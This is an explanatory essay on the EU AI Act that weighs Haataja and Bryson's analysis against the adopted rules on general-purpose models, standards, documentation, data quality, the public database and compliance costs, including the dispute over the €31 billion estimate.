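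Haataja and Bryson welcomed the Parliament's approach to model makers. Its text would have required makers of foundation models to manage risks, govern their training data, evaluate the model and give the companies building on it extensive documentation. Makers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Haataja and Bryson also applauded plans for measurement authorities to develop shared benchmarks, citing Haataja's *Wired* article. On their reading, a model's maker would not be responsible for other companies' applications as long as the model worked as its documentation specified. This makes the documentation very important, because a company building on the model has to deal with any weakness the maker discloses.

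Haataja and Bryson expected competition to help, because companies building high-risk systems would choose the models that are easiest to audit. This is plausible for model makers that get a lot of revenue from such companies, but a maker that earns most of its money from consumer subscriptions might find it cheaper to forbid high-risk uses in its terms.

In October 2024, Haataja said on *How AI Happens*, a podcast from the data company Sama, that "use and use-context-related risks are the major source of risks," which agrees with the 2023 paper. But she also said that third-party risks are "way bigger" with generative AI. If so, the company that decides how to use a model depends heavily on a supplier whose model it can't fully inspect, and it can carry the duties only if the supplier gives it enough information.

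### Risks that come from the model

Critics doubted that a law based on how AI is used could deal with general-purpose models at all. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* points out that a system with no single purpose is hard to classify, and that the scale of its adoption makes future risks hard to predict. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch wanted politicians to stop the companies that develop and implement such systems from avoiding responsibility for how people use them. In *Fragile foundations*, a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Washington (2025) argues that generative AI has entered education and workplaces with little scrutiny of the underlying technology.

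How much this weakens Haataja and Bryson's view depends on the risk. If a model ranks women's CVs lower, the company building the recruitment tool can test for the bias, correct the scores or choose another model. It can't change what the model learned, and other models may share the bias, but it can decide not to sell the tool. Assigning responsibility by use works fairly well here, provided the model's maker gives the company enough information.

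Haataja and Bryson wrote that the severity of AI risks "can only fully be assessed and mitigated with a clear-use case in mind". This is too strong as a general claim, and it works badly for a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The attacker will not act as a responsible provider and do a conformity assessment, so only the maker can test for the dangerous ability before release and try to limit it. Their recommendations were better than this principle, because they endorsed duties for foundation models that included evaluation and risk management whatever the model's eventual use.

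### The rules for general-purpose models as adopted

The final Act combines the two approaches. Article 25 keeps the rule Haataja and Bryson liked, under which anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The software company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool must therefore meet the high-risk requirements.

The rule can also apply to the employer. Suppose a small firm sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank its applicants instead of buying a recruitment tool. Under the wording of Article 25, the firm has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it would appear to take on a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. This follows from basing responsibility on use, but it fits poorly with Haataja and Bryson's starting point that people who can't evaluate a complex product should not have to answer for it, since the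 firm may understand the chatbot hardly better than its applicants do.

The original provider must normally help whoever takes over its role. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and they allow fines for refusing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) similarly called on regulators to mandate a flow of critical information between the companies involved. However, a provider is exempt if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on information and assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a supplier that forbids high-risk uses is unlikely to sign one. The small firm could therefore end up with all of a provider's duties and little of the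 information it needs to meet them.

Articles 53 and 55 deal with the models themselves. Compared with the Parliament's text, they ask less of most makers and more of a few:

- The documentation duties don't apply to a maker that releases its model openly under a free licence. The Parliament had included open-source models.
- Evaluation and risk reduction are compulsory only for models with systemic risk, but there the maker must use standardised methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The exemption for open models does not apply to them.

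A maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the criteria for systemic risk. It can argue that the model is still safe enough not to be classified as a systemic risk, but the Commission decides. These duties apply however customers use the model, so here the legislators did not accept that risk depends only on use. A company that fine-tunes a model may also take on a model maker's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

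Until a harmonised standard is available, makers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following it is voluntary, but a company that declines must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

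The duties on makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models (with access to the source code if necessary), have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among that year's changes. The Office can now inspect business premises and impose daily penalties when supervising AI systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model.

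Some of these powers could help with the third-party risks Haataja described. If a national authority can't finish investigating a recruitment tool because it lacks information about the model inside it, the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The company that built the tool can also complain to the AI Office about the model's maker. Article 89 gives this right only to "downstream providers", so an employer that merely uses the tool would have to go through its supplier or the national authority.

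## How to show compliance, and what it costs

Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity and don't need an outside body to check a system before it goes on sale. The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, checks that its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) satisfies the Act, and that the tool's technical documentation shows how the tool meets each requirement. The maker also confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark also found on toys and appliances, and registers the tool in an EU database.

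The requirements are general. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without the Act specifying how often the company's tool may misjudge an applicant. Harmonised standards should supply the missing detail. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC draft it. The Commission then reviews the draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can comply in another way, but they must then show that their solution is good enough. Providers of biometric systems also need an outside assessment if they don't use the standards.

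### The case for standards, and the risk of capture

Haataja and Bryson supported this arrangement in 2022. They expected companies to interpret such broad requirements very differently, and thought a standards committee would do better than each company alone. A committee can draw on industry, researchers and NGOs from several disciplines, and it follows an established drafting method with critical review before approval. If a standard is missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications". They also expected market surveillance data to show whether systems that followed the standards actually met the law's requirements.

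The point about expertise is convincing, especially for a start-up with five engineers and no lawyer. Market surveillance is a weaker safeguard, because an authority would have to examine many systems to discover that the standard itself was at fault, and by then companies would have sold the products.

Haataja and Bryson also warned that all standards are open to regulatory capture and can become barriers to market entry. A large company can pay staff to sit on committees for years, and may favour requirements that it already meets but that smaller rivals would find expensive. They therefore wanted the law to treat certification as evidence of due diligence without making it compulsory. The final Act is close to this, since following a standard is voluntary. But a small company that doesn't follow the standard loses the presumption of conformity and may have to justify every choice, so a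 captured standard would still put it at a disadvantage.

There is some reason to think capture is a real danger here. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the joint CEN-CENELEC committee, and the Commission said it had no documents showing them. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, but two days later the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Without the affiliations, outsiders can't easily check either the complaint or Haataja and Bryson's claim that representation is typically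 wide.

### Can a standards committee settle questions of rights?

Even a well-balanced committee may be the wrong body for some decisions. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of equally qualified female applicants. Engineers can specify how to measure the gap, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable, because that is a legal and political question. *The European Union's AI Act*, an academic chapter on the law, finds "good reasons for skepticism" about the Act's regulatory architecture. The Ada Lovelace Institute called the draft Act ambitious but flawed, and attributed the flaws partly to the constraints of the EU's general template for product-safety law. Haataja and Bryson had considered the use of that template a strength of the Act.

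Their best answer is the Commission's fallback power, which survived in Article 41. It applies in several cases, including when standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Using this power would at least move the decision to a public institution, but the Commission would need the expertise and the will to do so. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that is consistent with the law, but it sends observers to the committee and its staff have reviewed the drafts.

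The first standard, EN 18286, largely avoids the problem because it deals with procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The description by the British standards body BSI, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), lists data management, supply chains, incident reporting and consultation on fundamental rights among the standard's topics. This consultation may bring back some of the participation that the Act left voluntary.

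As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only harmonised standard for the Act. Those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are still to come, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerates when it claims that EN 18286 "changes everything". A company that follows the standard can rely on the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the accuracy of its hiring tool.

### Technical documentation

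Haataja and Bryson thought the documentation duties in the 2021 proposal were detailed enough for a proper assessment and matched good engineering practice reasonably well. The table follows their list and uses a CV-ranking tool as the example.

| Part of the documentation | What it might contain for a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, version, accountable people, hardware and software, instructions for use |
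| Development | Design choices, any outside model, datasheets on the training CVs, tests for accuracy, bias and security |
| Monitoring and control | Expected accuracy, known limitations, required input, how recruiters can overrule a ranking |
| Risk management | Identified risks, such as marking down career breaks; measures taken; remaining risk |
| Changes | A record of every change to the tool |
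| Standards | Harmonised standards and other specifications applied |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy of the signed declaration |
| Monitoring after sale | A plan for collecting and reviewing results from employers |

Haataja and Bryson wanted this information to come from the system itself, meaning its code, revision history, data and hardware. They warned against "Volkswagening" the documentation, an allusion to the carmaker whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. A company that keeps one account for regulators and another for its engineers pays for the documentation twice, and the two accounts soon stop matching. Tools that extract the information automatically would reduce both problems. A revision history can show that someone removed a variable from the model, but a person still has to explain why and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

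The adopted Act kept these main parts in Annex IV. It also lets small and medium-sized companies provide the information in a simplified form, which partly provides the proportionate documentation that Haataja and Bryson wanted.

### Instructions for use

They expected one document, the instructions for use, to have particular influence on the supply chain and to find its way into contracts. It gives the deployer:

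- the provider's contact details;
- the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, its performance on the people it is intended for, and the input data it needs;
- changes to the system that the provider planned from the start;
- measures for human oversight, including help with interpreting the output;
- the system's expected lifetime and maintenance.

The proposal required specifications of the input data only "when appropriate", and Haataja and Bryson asked the legislators to delete those words. This was good advice, because an employer that wants to rank warehouse workers needs to know if the provider designed the tool for graduates' CVs. But Article 13 of the final Act kept the condition and also applied it to information about how the system performs on particular groups. A provider with embarrassing results for one group has some room to argue that publishing them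 is not appropriate.

### Data quality

Haataja and Bryson called a requirement for datasets "free of bias" completely implausible, because even complete data reflect the biases of an imperfect world. For example, if a company's managers had preferred men, a complete and accurate record of its past hiring decisions would be biased. Haataja and Bryson feared that an impossible standard would invite frivolous lawsuits and ridicule, and wanted the law to require documented due diligence, best practice and proportionate effort instead.

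Haataja and Bryson's wording differed slightly from the proposal's, which required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Their criticism applies equally to that version, since no large dataset is free of errors. The legislators accepted the substance of the criticism, and Article 10 now requires data to be sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible" free of errors and complete. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This is a duty to make an effort, as Haataja and Bryson had asked. The drawback is that two companies can make very different efforts and both call them appropriate, at least until there is a harmonised standard on data.

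### The public database

The 2021 proposal included a public EU database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which Haataja and Bryson called a "well-hidden, golden secret". They expected buyers to use it to compare products and verify conformity, and journalists and researchers to use it to connect an incident with similar systems elsewhere. Providers would lose some privacy from competitors and critics, but the paperwork would be minimal because they would already have written most of it for the conformity assessment.

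They also wanted to let providers of any AI system register it in the database voluntarily. A small firm whose product suddenly became popular could then register early, and they thought courts should treat this as evidence of good practice if the product later caused harm. This seems optimistic, because voluntary registration also attracts scrutiny and is, on its own, little evidence of how carefully the firm tested its product.

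The final Act kept the database but did not extend it to every AI system. Entries include the system's purpose and, in most areas, its instructions for use. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, so outside scrutiny is weakest where people have the least choice about whether AI is used on them. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies don't have to, so a job applicant can learn from the database that a ranking tool exists but not which employers use it.

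### How to prepare

The 2022 paper has practical advice scattered through it, which an organisation could follow in this order:

1. **List the systems.** An AI register records each system's purpose, data and risks. Haataja and Bryson recommended one as a way to document a whole portfolio systematically. (Saidot sells software for this.)
2. **Give each system an owner.** They saw this, together with keeping the documentation up to date, as the main challenge. For the hiring tool, the owner could be the head of recruitment, with an engineer responsible for the technical parts.
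3. **Reuse data-protection processes.** An organisation that already assesses risks under the GDPR can adapt the same structures. It will still need to add systems that handle no personal data, which the AI Act may cover too.
4. **Start the documentation now.** Haataja and Bryson wrote that nobody should "use missing standards as an excuse" for neglecting it. Some rewriting will be necessary when the standards arrive, but a company can't easily reconstruct years later why it chose its training data.
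5. **Put terms into contracts.** They expected procurement to change the market before the law applied, and cited Amsterdam's contractual terms for algorithms. A buyer can ask for documentation and test results. Contracts matter even more since the 2026 amendments, because a tool already on sale in December 2027 may stay exempt for years.
6. **Monitor the system after launch.** Performance data from deployers and reports from the people affected will reveal some problems. Haataja and Bryson also advised companies to welcome public criticism as a quick way of finding harm.

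Haataja does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 postponement or on the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme for companies that pledge to start complying early. Judging by the advice about missing standards, Haataja would probably tell companies to keep preparing. That advice does not settle whether the delay was right, since it can be sensible for a company to start work before it is fair to fine it for not finishing.

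### What compliance costs

Haataja and Bryson said in 2022 that most of the Commission's cost estimates looked reasonable and agreed with their practical experience. The Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the high-risk requirements for a typical AI project costing €170,000. Haataja and Bryson's paper puts this at about 4 to 5% of the project's cost, but those amounts work out to 3.5 to 4.1%.

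The table adds the other costs one at a time, for a company that builds a system and uses it itself. The last two come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners did for the Commission, as reported in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021).

| Cost | Amount | Running total | Share of a €170,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
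| Outside assessment, if needed | €3,000–7,500 | €9,000–14,500 | 5.3–8.5% |
| Human oversight, first year | €5,000–8,000 | €14,000–22,500 | 8–13% |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | €207,000–352,500 | 122–207% |
| Its maintenance, first year | €71,400 | €278,400–423,900 | 164–249% |

Few companies would pay all of these costs. Most Annex III providers need no outside assessment, and when one company sells an AI system to another, the buyer pays for the oversight. The costs also overlap slightly, because the study's figure for the quality management system includes the conformity assessment of one product. Whether a company already has a quality management system affects its costs far more than everything else combined. The cost of such a system is also mostly fixed. If ten products shared one at no extra cost, setting it up would add €19,300 to €33,000 to each, or 11 to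 19% of a typical project.

The Commission left out the cost of a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer, but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring software, which EU product-safety law had not previously covered. Haataja and Bryson mentioned an existing, audited system only as an assumption behind the price of outside assessment. Their summary therefore makes compliance look much cheaper than it would be for a new company.

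The final Act softens this somewhat. A provider's quality management system must be proportionate to the size of its organisation, and the smallest companies can meet parts of the requirement in a simplified way. But Haataja and Bryson had asked what happens to a start-up whose system grows from affecting 4 people to 40 million while its purpose stays the same. An organisation's size is a poor measure of how many people its system affects, because a successful software company can reach millions with very few staff.

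### The dispute over €31 billion

*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Benjamin Mueller, 2021) announced the findings of a report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry US think tank ITIF. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20% and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

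That August, Haataja and Bryson replied, concentrating on costs to individual organisations and leaving the economy as a whole for later. They thought the Center had missed, among other things, that the Commission's impact assessment and its supporting study were separate sources. The Commission had deliberately left some of the study's cost categories out of its own figures.

CEPS examined the calculation in September. Its study had estimated compliance costs of 17% for a high-risk system whose provider met none of the requirements beforehand. Mueller had apparently applied this percentage to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Companies also do some of the required work anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate. CEPS was defending its own study, but it was right about the error. Correcting only for the share of high-risk systems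 reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion.

Mueller answered similar criticism from the Commission in Tech Monitor. He called the 10% assumption arbitrary and said that up to 35% of the European economy was in sectors the high-risk list covered. But as CEPS and the Commission pointed out, the list covers particular uses, not whole sectors. Even if 35% of AI spending were high-risk, Mueller's method would give about €11 billion, so his answer doesn't support the original figure. His argument that the share could grow is stronger, since the Commission can add to the list.

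The law exists largely because of careless providers, which now have to pay for testing they had skipped. Careful providers may have little left to do. Mueller's further argument, that there would be no need for the law if companies already met the requirements, overlooks this difference.

The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. It is roughly the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year. A Commission official objected that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices, concerned companies with 100 employees, and described a "truly exceptional case". But CEPS accepted that these costs were relevant for small companies without such a system. Mueller replied that if most established companies already had one, the law would favour them over new entrants. That is a good argument, and it resembles Haataja and Bryson's own worry that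 standards could be barriers to entry.

### A more recent estimate

The €31 billion figure is still cited despite the criticism. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues that the Act is backfiring, uses it in the headline. It also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that gives an annual operational cost of €300,000, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These appear to be yearly costs for a company, so they are not comparable with the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 for one system.

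Most of the €300,000 is for certification, which the Act does not require of most Annex III providers. Customers may demand a certificate anyway, in which case the voluntary approach Haataja and Bryson favoured would save a small company little. The figure supports their 2022 warning that costs could become disproportionate if legislators made outside verification compulsory for many more systems.
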